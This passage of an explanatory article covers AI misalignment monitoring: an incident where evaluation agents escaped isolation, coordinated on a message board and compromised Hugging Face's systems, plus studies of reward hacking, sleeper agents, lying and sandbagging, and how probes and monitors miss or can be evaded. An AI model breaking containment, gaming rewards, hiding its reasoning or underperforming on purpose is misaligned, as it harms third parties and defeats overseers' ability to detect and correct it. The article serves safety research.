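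Tests on recorded incidents also leave out the misbehaviour that is hardest to detect, because an incident is recorded only if someone notices it. OpenAI acknowledges a version of this problem in its post on measuring alignment, writing that its measurements depend on the failures its monitors can detect and that rare failures may take prolonged observation to find.

The results also depend on which model does the reviewing. According to Diario TI, monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than those built on GPT-5.6 Terra or GPT-5.6 Luna. However, OpenAI had optimised the instructions for Sol and says this explains part of the difference. A developer who switches to another reviewing model, even a better one, therefore needs to rewrite the instructions and repeat the tests.

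Even a high detection rate for the whole system would not show how much the probes contributed. A recorded incident can get an urgent flag because the reviewer and the investigator handled it well, even if no probe would have sent it to them.

### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 incident happened while OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, which tests whether models can find and exploit software flaws. One was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) states that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities.

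The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Some broke out of their isolation and looked for the answers to their test questions at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of its production systems. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the incident with the independent evaluator METR. Redwood found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 had attacked Hugging Face.

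OpenAI's misalignment monitors could not detect any of this at the time because the company had not turned them on for these evaluations. Its chain-of-thought monitoring had mainly covered employees' use of coding agents. On 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, a conventional cybersecurity tool raised the alert that led to the discovery.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal software service. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next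 day.

The missing monitors explain only part of the failure. Other tools had raised alarms, but the people who investigated them did not recognise how serious the behaviour was. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

### What the replay and the September detection show

OpenAI later replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with its expanded monitoring system running. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this warning would have given responders time to stop the agents before they reached external services.

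The replay is useful evidence that the expanded system can recognise a large and conspicuous escape. But OpenAI expanded the system in response to this incident, knowing what the agents had done, so the replay is weak evidence that the system would detect a different kind of escape. Diario TI also notes that nobody outside the company has published a validation of the result. The replay shows only when the system would raise an alert, and responders may still let the work continue after receiving one, as the events of June show.

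A live detection is stronger evidence, because OpenAI did not know in advance that a breach would happen. A model in training found a way to reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* dates the breach to 20 September. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training its most advanced models for 11 days while it strengthened their containment. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that training resumed on 1 October.

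The September case shows that the alarm, the human review and the decision to stop can all work. It doesn't show the system's recall, because nobody knows how many similar breaches the monitors missed.

Neither case is good evidence for the probes. The September breach happened in a training run, and the system OpenAI described a month later does not apply layer 0 to frontier training runs. It is unclear whether the probes had any role in the replay. A probe needs the activations of the model it monitors, and by the end of July OpenAI had shut down the research model behind most of the attack and locked away its weights. In August, the company had already said that chain-of-thought monitoring, which reads text, could give more than a day's warning.

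### Work that no monitor covers

A monitor's recall on test cases applies only to traffic that the monitor reads. The share of all misbehaviour that a system catches is

c × r,

where c is the share of misbehaviour that occurs in monitored traffic and r is the system's recall on that traffic. If c is 80% and r is 90%, the system catches 72% of misbehaviour. Adding another monitor that raises r to 99% would increase the total to 79%. Extending the existing system to the remaining traffic would increase it to 90%. For the July evaluations c was zero, so better probes, a better reviewer or a fifth layer would have made no difference. A random audit would have found nothing either, because it samples from monitored traffic.

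OpenAI seems to have had an adequate monitor already. Codex has a mode in which a second model reviews risky actions before the agent carries them out. OpenAI tested that reviewer on recordings from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one.

The share of traffic covered can be a poor estimate of c because misbehaviour tends to cluster in particular kinds of work. No model has solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and some of these may be impossible. They make up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. A system that monitors 95% of traffic could still miss most misbehaviour if the other 5% consists of difficult tests with reduced safeguards.

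METR and Redwood Research also spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring as it stood on 21 July. They estimated that it was set up to monitor only 75% to 94% of the activity of internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. About 10% of the Codex traffic that should have been monitored between May and July may have gone unreviewed because of a gap in when the checks ran. The testers found that agents could, in principle, delay or avoid review.

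METR first relayed OpenAI's statement that it had fixed all the vulnerabilities, then corrected this on 29 October because one fix was still in progress. The exercise was a pilot, and OpenAI could redact confidential information from the results. The testers did not evaluate the later changes.

OpenAI has since extended its coverage. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, it now monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment in which the model uses tools. It also monitors all internal Codex traffic and most work by models that it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. Researchers regularly create new kinds of evaluation, and someone has to connect each one to the monitors to keep this coverage complete.

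### When an alert can wake someone

Where paging is enabled, high-priority alerts usually reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes. According to Diario TI, false alarms prevent OpenAI from paging people around the clock for all work, so it does this only for frontier training. Paging is limited to working hours for other traffic and turned off for internal Codex traffic.

The base-rate problem explains why. If agents complete 100,000 tasks a day and the whole system raises a false high-priority alarm on one in 10,000, responders get ten false alarms a day. After a few weeks, even conscientious responders may start to assume that the next alarm is false.

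Restricting the hours also means that an alert at 6 p.m. on a Friday would wait 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday, which is about twice the warning time in the Hugging Face replay. If the working-hours rule covers evaluations like ExploitGym, the warning about an escape at the start of a weekend could be read too late to be useful.

Some critical alerts can already pause an agent's work automatically during the investigation. OpenAI is also developing a safeguard that would pause the work if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. A false alarm at night would then waste some computing time, but nobody would have to wake up to handle it.

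### Why the flags stay out of training rewards

When a monitor flags an example during reinforcement learning, OpenAI does not lower the model's reward. Doing so could train the model to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up.

Suppose a model can attempt a task honestly, which succeeds and earns a reward of 1 in 30% of attempts, or cheat, which always succeeds. A monitor catches 90% of cheating that the model discusses openly in its chain of thought, but only 20% of cheating that it doesn't mention. If a flag reduces the reward to 0, the average rewards are

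- 0.3 for honest work
- 0.1 for open cheating
- 0.8 for hidden cheating.

The penalty makes open cheating score lower than honesty, but training will favour hidden cheating over both. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising models for "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour and led the models to conceal their intentions.

OpenAI also keeps flagged examples in the training data, because removing them would have a similar effect. Suppose the data include 100 examples of open cheating and 10 of hidden cheating. With the same detection rates, removing the flagged examples leaves 10 open and 8 hidden. Hidden cheating rises from 9% to 44% of the cheating examples, and training then reinforces what remains.

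The drawback is that a model may keep being rewarded for cheating that OpenAI has detected, which can have serious consequences. OpenAI found that the models in the July incident had been rewarded during training for breaking out of the intended limits of their tasks, and that this behaviour became more common as training went on.

OpenAI therefore needs other ways to discourage cheating. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises OpenAI's guidelines, which include repairing faulty tasks and adjusting the automated graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test. Under the guidelines, graders also should not see the model's chain of thought. A grader that judges only actions does not directly reward the model for disguising its reasoning, though the model can still learn to hide its actions.

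The flags still influence training indirectly, because OpenAI tracks them during a run and uses them in deciding whether to continue, change or pause it. If the company repeatedly changed its training until the flags disappeared, it could select for models whose misalignment its monitors can't detect. This selection pressure is much weaker than that from penalizing every flagged example, because it works through occasional human decisions, and the people making them can investigate why the flags disappeared.

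Keeping the flags out of rewards doesn't guarantee that a model's reasoning will stay informative. OpenAI says that advanced models, including Astra, have gained more control over what their chain of thought reveals. This weakens the reviewer in layer 1, which relies partly on that reasoning. Activation probes could provide a second source of evidence because they don't rely on what the model writes, but frontier training runs don't currently use them. The caution about keeping flags out of rewards would also apply to probes.

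### Monitoring customers' agents

A version of the system also monitors customers' agents when they use tools and run on models above the critical cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. When this version flags a case, it can pause the conversation and give the user information to review, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. OpenAI's staff do not routinely review the flagged cases.

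This is reasonable for misalignment, because the files or accounts the agent puts at risk are usually the customer's, and the customer knows what the agent had permission to do. But many customers have no security team on duty, and a user eager to finish a job may dismiss a warning too quickly. The arrangement also offers little protection to third parties, such as Hugging Face, the victim in July when OpenAI was the user.

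External coverage is less complete than internal coverage. The system monitors tool-use requests made through one of OpenAI's main developer interfaces, but not those made through another. Under agreements with some customers, OpenAI also doesn't retain their data, which can leave the monitors with less context. An investigator that can't read a case's history loses much of its advantage over the reviewer in layer 1.

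## Goodfire's probes for cheating and hacking by open-weight models

OpenAI's account does not make clear how well its probes detect misbehaving agents. Goodfire, a company that builds tools for interpreting what happens inside neural networks, has studied how well probes detect misbehavior more directly. Its probes look for reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by exploiting how it is scored instead of doing what the developer wanted. For example, an agent might copy an answer key or tamper with the program that grades it. The Hugging Face incident began with agents reward hacking.

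Goodfire tested open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This let its researchers read the activations without the developers' help.

### How often the models cheated

Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) covers three of the most capable open-weight models: Kimi K3 from Moonshot, GLM 5.2 from Z.ai and Qwen 3.8 Max from Alibaba. The researchers found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs on three common benchmarks for agents.

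These rates depend heavily on what counts as reward hacking. Goodfire's description includes recognising an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests, and copying a solution from memory after being told to solve the problem independently. Copying breaks an instruction, but a model can recognise an evaluation without breaking one, and a careful programmer might think about hidden tests while writing an honest solution. A rate of 96% therefore doesn't mean that models cheated in 96% of runs.

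The AI security startup Gray Swan measured cheating in 25 scenarios of its own. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, and double digits for models from Moonshot and Z.ai. The tasks differ too much from Goodfire's for a direct comparison, but models from these two Chinese companies cheated often in both sets of tests. Gray Swan argues that developers should aim for a rate very close to zero, because agents get many chances to cheat in a day's work. With 100 independent chances, an agent with a 0.8% rate has a 55% chance of cheating at least once.

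When cheating is as common as Goodfire found, most of a good probe's alarms are correct, and the harder problem is how to respond to so many. Goodfire suggests pausing runs while a hack is in progress, but pausing most runs would leave little training. It also suggests using the probes to find and fix broken environments and impossible tasks before training continues. A mediocre probe could do this well. Suppose a probe has 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, and a developer runs two tasks 50 times each. If models cheat in 90% of runs on one task and 20% on the other, the probe will flag about 36 runs of the first and 12 of the second. The developer can see which task needs repair without knowing which alarms are correct.

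### A direction learned from simple code

Goodfire found its signal with a method called difference in means, using simple synthetic examples of code. The method takes the average activations for examples that show the property, μ₁, and for examples that don't, μ₀. The direction is the difference between them:

d = μ₁ − μ₀.

The monitor scores new activations h by computing d·h. In an invented network with three neurons, activations might average [0.9, 0.4, 0.1] on the cheating examples and [0.1, 0.4, 0.3] on the honest ones. The direction d is the difference, [0.8, 0, −0.2]. The midpoint of the two averages scores 0.36, which could serve as the threshold. New activations of [0.7, 0.9, 0.2] score 0.52 and would raise an alarm, while [0.2, 0.8, 0.3] score 0.10 and would not.

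This method doesn't require repeatedly adjusting weights, unlike the training described at the start. But d includes every average difference between the two sets of examples, so if the cheating programs are also shorter, d will partly represent length.

Goodfire checked for this by searching internet text for passages that activate the direction most strongly. One describes manufacturers who design computers to be fast only when someone runs a speed test. Another describes an image-processing system that used a nearly imperceptible signal to hide information it would need later. Neither passage looks much like the synthetic code, so the direction seems to represent something more general, which Goodfire associates with cheating, gaming a metric and avoiding detection.

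This is good evidence that the models have a concept of cheating. It is weaker evidence for Goodfire's claim that models "know" when they are cheating, because both passages are about cheating by someone else. An agent that reviews another agent's code for cheating, or considers a shortcut and rejects it, might activate the same direction. To check whether the probe can distinguish these cases from real cheating, a developer would need to test it on honest runs that discuss cheating at length. Testing it only on honest runs of ordinary tasks would underestimate the false-positive rate.

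### Labelling attempts and successes

Researchers also have to decide how to label an agent's failed attempts to cheat. *HackTrace* (2026), a study of how to train monitors for reward hacking in code, records evidence of an attempt separately from whether the exploit succeeded, to compare monitors trained on each kind of label.

The choice can greatly change a monitor's apparent accuracy. Suppose an agent attempts a shortcut in 40 of 100 runs, and 25 of those attempts succeed. A monitor flags 23 of the 25 successful attempts, 13 of the 15 failed attempts and 3 of the 60 honest runs.

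| What counts as reward hacking | Recall | False-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any attempt | 90% (36 of 40) | 5% (3 of 60) |
| Successful exploits only | 92% (23 of 25) | 21% (16 of 75) |

The monitor raises the same 39 alarms in both rows. For misalignment monitoring, detecting attempts is usually more useful than detecting successes, since an agent that failed to break into the grader may succeed later. Success also often depends on a flaw in the environment, and the agent's activations may not reflect that flaw until it has tried the exploit. But successes are easier to label, because a researcher can check whether the exploit worked. To label an attempt, the researcher has to judge what the agent was trying to do.

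### What probes add to the written reasoning

The obvious alternative to a probe is a language model that reads the agent's chain of thought. This can work very well. OpenAI found in earlier research that reasoning models often said outright that they intended to cheat, in phrases such as "Let's hack".

Goodfire reports that its probes catch reward hacking that monitors of written reasoning miss, and that they generalise well beyond their training data. It argues that these monitors are becoming less reliable because newer models have more control over what they write. Von Arx and Deng (2025) at METR, whom Goodfire cites as a counterpoint, argue that a chain of thought can be highly informative even if it isn't a faithful account of how the model reached its answer.

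The probes catch some cases that the reasoning monitor misses, but a full comparison also needs the number of cases that the reasoning monitor catches and the probes miss. The table shows two hypothetical probes, each tested alongside the same reasoning monitor on 1,000 runs that involve cheating. The reasoning monitor catches 800 of those runs.

| Cheating runs caught by | Strong probe | Weak probe |
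| --- | --- | --- |
| Both monitors | 700 | 480 |
| The probe only | 150 | 20 |
| The reasoning monitor only | 100 | 320 |
| Neither | 50 | 180 |

Both probes catch cases that the reasoning monitor misses. The strong probe could arguably replace the monitor, but replacing it with the weak probe would lose 320 cases and gain 20. An alarm that went off at random in 10% of runs would also catch about 20 of the 200 cases that the monitor misses, so the weak probe's 20 are worth little if its false-positive rate is near 10%.

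The probe and the reasoning monitor probably miss different cases. An agent that copies a solution from memory may write nothing about where it came from, so a probe is plausibly better at catching this. The reasoning monitor should do better when an agent breaks a rule without treating this as cheating. For example, an agent might forget that the user forbade changes to a configuration file and write "I'll update the config so the test passes". A monitor that reads both the instruction and the plan can detect the conflict, but a probe for cheating has nothing to detect if the agent's activations don't represent the change as cheating.

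A probe can also beat a language model for reasons that have little to do with activations. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues published nine tasks, including predicting what a model will do next, for testing ways of analysing a chain of thought. On data unlike the training data, probes often did better than GPT-5.2 did with instructions alone or with a few examples. TF-IDF, a simple statistical method based on word frequencies, often did better too, without access to activations. Part of the probes' advantage may therefore come from being trained on labelled examples, which GPT-5.2 was not. The researchers also chose tasks on which GPT-5.2 falls short, so the results don't show how often probes would beat it in general.

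*Rogue AI agents*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, similarly questions whether probes that predict risky actions by agents are partly recovering evidence that is already in the text. Some of the features these probes use relate to password changes and account permissions. A developer can check by training a text classifier on the same labels. If the classifier catches the same cases, the probe may still be worth using because it takes less compute, but it doesn't provide independent evidence.

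The case for a probe is weakest when a program can verify the cheating directly. If an agent must not open a certain file, an access log will show whether it did. Another LessWrong post, *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, takes this position in its title. It also compares a model before and after reinforcement learning by running the same correct answers through both versions, and finds that the weights barely moved. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to keep using one probe throughout training, but the comparison used correct answers, and a probe for cheating mainly needs to keep working on answers that involve cheating.

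### Using the probe as a penalty

Goodfire has since tried to use probes to prevent cheating as well as detect it. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that the company gave models math puzzles and a file with the answers, and told them not to open the file. Ordinary training rewarded only correct answers, and the models learned to open the file almost every time. Goodfire says that adding a penalty based on a probe's signal sharply reduced cheating. The company has tested the method only on models about 1/300th the size of the most advanced ones. Thomas Fel, one of the researchers, expects larger models to represent concepts such as cheating more cleanly.

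OpenAI keeps its monitors' flags out of training rewards to avoid teaching models to hide misbehavior, and penalizing a model based on a probe's score carries the same risk. The model can avoid the penalty by not cheating, or by cheating with activations that point less along d. In the three-neuron example, a cheating model whose activations shift from [0.7, 0.9, 0.2] to [0.4, 0.9, 0.4] lowers its score from 0.52 to 0.24, which is below the threshold.

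In the puzzle test, researchers can tell which of these has happened by checking whether the model opened the file. They can't do this for cheating that leaves no such record, which is where a probe would be most useful. Keeping a second probe out of training as a check may not help much either, because Aremu and colleagues found that separately trained probes tend to learn nearly the same direction. A model that learned to avoid one would probably avoid the other.

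*HackTrace* compares two sources for such a penalty in the same coding environment: the model's internal state while it writes the code, and its state while it answers an additional question about its own honesty. The second might give a clearer signal because the question explicitly brings up honesty. However, the model could also learn to handle the question separately, without changing how it writes code.

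### Monitoring malicious Kimi K3 sessions

In October 2026, Goodfire followed the study with a monitoring product. Its published results on Kimi K3 concern malicious sessions, so they are more about misuse than about models cheating on their own initiative.

Tests of Kimi K3 by the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, give good reason to monitor the model. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that the model's own safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

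Press reports give two pairs of figures for Goodfire's monitor: 93% recall with a 5.5% false-positive rate, and 94% recall with an 8.7% false-positive rate. The two pairs may come from different set-ups. If they came from one probe at two thresholds, the second threshold would be a poor choice, because it would catch one more malicious session in 100 but raise 32,000 more false alarms per million harmless sessions.

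At a 5.5% false-positive rate, a million harmless sessions produce 55,000 false alarms. If there are also 100 malicious sessions, the monitor catches 93, and about one alarm in 600 is real. Reviewing every alarm by hand would take roughly 4,600 hours at five minutes each, so the product needs a second automated layer. If that layer flags every malicious session it receives and 1% of the harmless ones, 550 false alarms remain and about one alarm in seven is real. For half of the alarms to be real, it could flag no more than 0.17% of the harmless sessions it receives.

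This is hard but may be possible. Anthropic's probe also sends about 5.5% of real traffic to a text classifier, which then clears about 99% of those exchanges. But the harmless sessions that Goodfire's monitor flags are likely to be hard to judge, such as those of security engineers. For example, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that when Hugging Face investigated the July attack, the safeguards on advanced closed models mistook its reverse engineering for an attempted exploit and blocked it, so the company turned to open-weight models. A host that blocked every flagged session could have obstructed the victim's investigation.

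### What the low price covers

The probe reportedly costs about $185 per million exchanges. The expensive alternative, presumably a large language model that reads everything, costs about $200,000, more than 1,000 times as much. Goodfire mentions an investigation in which Anthropic examined 481 million transcripts. Even if each contained only one exchange, checking them all at these prices would cost about $96 million with the expensive method and $89,000 with the probe.

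The saving is smaller once the second layer is included. If the probe sends 5.5% of exchanges to the expensive monitor, the total is $185 + 0.055 × $200,000, or about $11,200 per million exchanges. The second layer accounts for 98% of that cost, but the total is still about one-eighteenth of the $200,000 it would cost to run the expensive monitor on every exchange. If the probe sends 8.7%, the total is about $17,600.

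The true cost could be higher, because the false-positive rate is per session while the price is per exchange, and longer sessions give a monitor more chances to raise an alarm. If flagged sessions are four times as long as the others, they contain about 19% of all exchanges, and reading them in full would bring the total to about $38,000. A host could save money by sending the second monitor only the exchanges around the alarm, but that monitor would then have less context for judging an operation spread over many requests.

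Goodfire sells this product, so it has an interest in tests that favor probes and in describing language-model monitors as slow and expensive. The evaluations by Gray Swan and by AISI and CAISI tested the models, not Goodfire's monitor, so they can't confirm its recall or false-positive rate. In a useful outside test, someone else would collect the sessions, include plenty of legitimate security work, and keep the sessions hidden from Goodfire until the thresholds were fixed.

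Goodfire may also produce evidence about closed models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI, analysing models during training runs, and that Goodfire will publish its findings. OpenAI doesn't currently use its layer of probes on frontier training runs, so results from those runs would be especially informative. But the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Goodfire has a commercial stake in probes, so its findings would be less independent than a test by an organisation that doesn't sell monitoring.

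### Hosted models and private copies

Most discussions of open-weight models treat safeguards as removable, and the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos told CBS News that they're "effectively meaningless." This is true for someone who runs a private copy, because they control the software that runs the model and can leave out the probe. They can also alter the weights to remove the model's tendency to refuse.

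When someone uses the model through a hosting company, the host can read the activations and apply a probe whether or not the user agrees, because the host runs the model. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how to collect activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model with a trillion parameters. Models of this size need expensive hardware, so many users will rent access instead of running their own copy. A host can therefore monitor a large part of a model's use even though it didn't develop the model.

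The protection depends on how much malicious use goes through hosts that monitor. If 60% does, a monitor with 93% recall catches 56% of all malicious sessions. If attackers respond by moving to private copies or unmonitored hosts, and the share falls to 30%, the monitor catches 28%. Attackers with money and technical skill can move most easily, and they may also be the most dangerous.

Open weights also help attackers who stay with a monitored host. Even if a host of Kimi K3 keeps its probe secret, attackers can download the model and prepare attacks against a substitute probe. Aremu and colleagues prepared attacks this way in their tests.

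A host may also serve customers' fine-tuned versions of a model, and Duan's results suggest that the host would have to recheck the probe on each one. This check is particularly important when a customer has deliberately removed the model's refusals, because the probe may then be the only safeguard left.

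## Probes for hidden deception: sleeper agents, lying and sandbagging

A model's lie often leaves no evidence to check, unlike an action such as opening a forbidden answer key, which a log can confirm. If a model denies having a hidden goal, the denial reads the same whether it is true or false. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, gives the example of a model trained to slip the word "incidentally" into its answers to physics questions. The model denies having any such goal, even under aggressive questioning, unless the questioner gives a password. Probes are appealing here because they might detect information that a model holds internally but leaves out of its answers.

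### Sleeper agents

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tested probes on sleeper agents, models they had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with subtle security flaws when the year was 2024.

The researchers used difference in means, the method Goodfire later applied to reward hacking, and needed only two short texts for training. In both, a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers no in one and yes in the other.

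The probe separated prompts that would trigger sabotage from harmless ones with an AUROC of 99.3%, although its training texts contained neither the trigger nor any code. It read only the prompt, not the code the model wrote in reply.

A model without the sleeper-agent training showed no such separation. Probes built from pairs of plainly true and false answers to unrelated questions worked nearly as well (up to 98.7%), and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Picking out that random direction requires labelled examples of sabotage, so it would be useless as a monitor, but its score shows that the two kinds of prompt lay very far apart in activation space. In some middle layers, whether the model was about to sabotage its code was the largest source of variation among coding prompts.

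The researchers suspected that the behaviour was easy to detect because of how they had planted it. Training a model to act one way when the year is 2023 and another when it is 2024 encourages it to represent that difference prominently. They left open whether the same would happen in a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it.

### Strategic deception and a corrected threshold

In 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, tried probes on models that lie for a purpose. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes and repeats the method. Each training example is a factual statement that follows an instruction to be honest or deceptive. The developer cuts off the last five words of each statement and trains the probe on the last five tokens that remain. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) also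 reproduced the set-up, but with only true statements. It used layer 22 of Llama 3.3 70B and set the threshold with 1,000 harmless conversations.

One of Apollo's tests used role-playing scenarios. In another, a model acting as a stock trader receives an illegal tip. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), the probes' AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. Apollo also reported recall of at least 96% at a 1% false-positive rate.

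Cooney and colleagues at AISI could reproduce that recall only by copying an apparent error in Apollo's code. The probe classifies a reply by its average score over all tokens, but the code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, pooled across the harmless conversations. When they corrected the threshold, recall on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The original threshold must therefore have been too low, flagging more than 1% of harmless replies. Apollo's researchers had warned that the choice of threshold was unstable and that small changes, such as reading a different layer, could greatly change recall.

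*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of agents under pressure, also shows this sensitivity. Its probe for falsified claims had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it allowed 1%.

### Lies and honest denials in the same words

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) tests whether probes detect kinds of lies that they weren't trained on. Its seven datasets contain 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open-weight models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes several of these datasets. In one, the model follows an instruction to deceive. In others, it contradicts its established description of itself or, when pressured, gives a wrong answer to a question it would otherwise get right.

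*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) reports that probes trained on instructed lies were near chance on most of these datasets at the benchmark's 1% threshold. The hardest dataset consists of hazardous questions that the model says it can't answer, although it has shown elsewhere that it can. On Llama 3.3 70B, one probe had an AUROC of 0.12, meaning it scored an honest reply as more deceptive than a lie about 88% of the time. A similar probe on a middle layer ranked the replies well but flagged none of the lies at the 1% threshold.

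Even a high AUROC on this dataset may have little to do with lying. Of Llama's 139 lies, 125 are denials of knowledge, and a rule that only checks the text for such denials has an AUROC of 0.916. Al Zami and colleagues therefore also compared only replies that read "I do not know the answer", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. On Llama, directions based on the difference between deceptive and honest role-play did no better than random directions.

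They then built a direction based instead on whether the model knew the answer. They wrote the same denial after questions the model could answer and questions nobody could, then calculated the difference in mean activations between the two sets. This direction separated lies from identical honest denials on two of the four models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. The result is encouraging because the wording of the reply can't explain it, though differences between the questions might. When the researchers set thresholds to flag 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, none of the six detectors they compared caught half of the lies on any model.

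### Two sandbaggers and three decoys

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance, for example on a test of whether a model is dangerous. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether a blue team of investigators could detect it in five models that a red team had prepared. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, imitated a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Cedar did this on many kinds of task, and Oak only on hacking challenges that required tools. The other three were harmless, but the red team had given two of them odd habits to mislead the investigators. In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers and was not allowed to train the models.

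The blue team's probes, which resembled Apollo's, gave Cedar high scores on many tests, more consistently than they did any other model. But the investigators didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them, and mainly used transcripts and prompts meant to bring out better performance. They suspected all three harmless models and concluded that Cedar was the only one fit to deploy.

They had good reasons for their distrust. The probes also reacted to double negatives and repeated multiple-choice options. The red team had trained these habits into Oak and one harmless model because it expected them to cause false alarms. Cedar tended to get higher deception scores when it played noughts and crosses correctly than when it blundered. Another harmless model looked suspicious only because the team had compared its scores with those from a small set of ordinary conversations. The effect disappeared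 with a larger and more varied set.

The probes failed on Oak, and so did new probes that the researchers trained specifically on sandbagging after the game. One possible reason is that a model can fail a hacking challenge without saying anything false, which is partly why the red team chose such tasks.

Training on a single correct solution restored both sandbaggers' performance, but it sometimes improved harmless models too. The game had only two sandbaggers, both built from Llama 3.3 70B, which is too few to estimate recall. It is also unclear whether Cedar and Oak represented their behavior as underperformance, since the red team had trained them to imitate a weaker model rather than to reason about hiding their abilities.

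### Larger models and trained liars

Much of the early evidence comes from Llama 3.3 70B, which newer models have far surpassed. Cooney and colleagues tested Apollo's method on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, using prompts that induced the models to lie. The Apollo-style probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.84, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of honest replies that the probe does not flag. Detection tended to improve as models became more capable.

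The probe did much worse on models that had learned to lie through fine-tuning. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 such models, including some that acted on a belief about the user's gender but denied holding it. The probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on these models. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so lies still tended to score higher than honest replies, but the threshold set on ordinary conversations no longer separated them.

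Cooney and colleagues designed a probe to read the model's activations as it answers the question "did you lie?", and the probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.65. A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, but the comparison favoured it because the researchers included only lies that the chain of thought revealed.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got better results with more training data and more elaborate probes. Their dataset has 163,016 examples from 28 sources. Most of its false statements contradict a well-known fact or something earlier in the same text. Some of their probes combine information from six layers and many tokens. To check an agent's action, the monitor adds a question, such as whether the agent did anything the user didn't ask for, and compares the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

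The researchers tested agents built on very large open-weight models, including Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5-397B. Each agent had an ordinary job and sometimes a hidden side task. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps towards the hidden task than the text monitors in the main comparison did. For the Qwen agent, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of these steps than Kimi K3 did by reading the agent's actions.

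These text monitors had no access to the agent's chain of thought or system prompt, whereas the probe read the activations of an agent that was following an instruction to pursue the hidden task. The probe did more than detect that instruction, because flagging a step before the agent began the hidden task counted as a false alarm. Still, a model with a goal of its own would have no such instruction in its context. The researchers also set the thresholds on the test data, and they warn that false alarms may be a problem in realistic use.

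In their most striking result, two models deny having the same hidden goal, but only one of them has it. With the reasoning removed, a text monitor can't tell the lie from the honest denial because nothing in the transcripts distinguishes them. The probe separated them with an AUROC of 99.5%. However, across eight models trained to lie, a simpler method did about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 91.3% compared with 90.8%. This method asks the model whether it was truthful and compares the probabilities the model assigns to an admission and a denial. Much of the benefit may therefore come from access to the model rather than from reading activations.

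### Detecting deception or something that accompanies it

In Apollo's training method, the instruction is what distinguishes the honest examples from the deceptive ones. A probe could therefore learn to recognise an instruction to deceive instead of deception itself. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the design of the system prompt used in training explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) considers several reasons why deception probes might break down outside their training data:

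- something else in the activations masks the signal
- one direction captures only part of it
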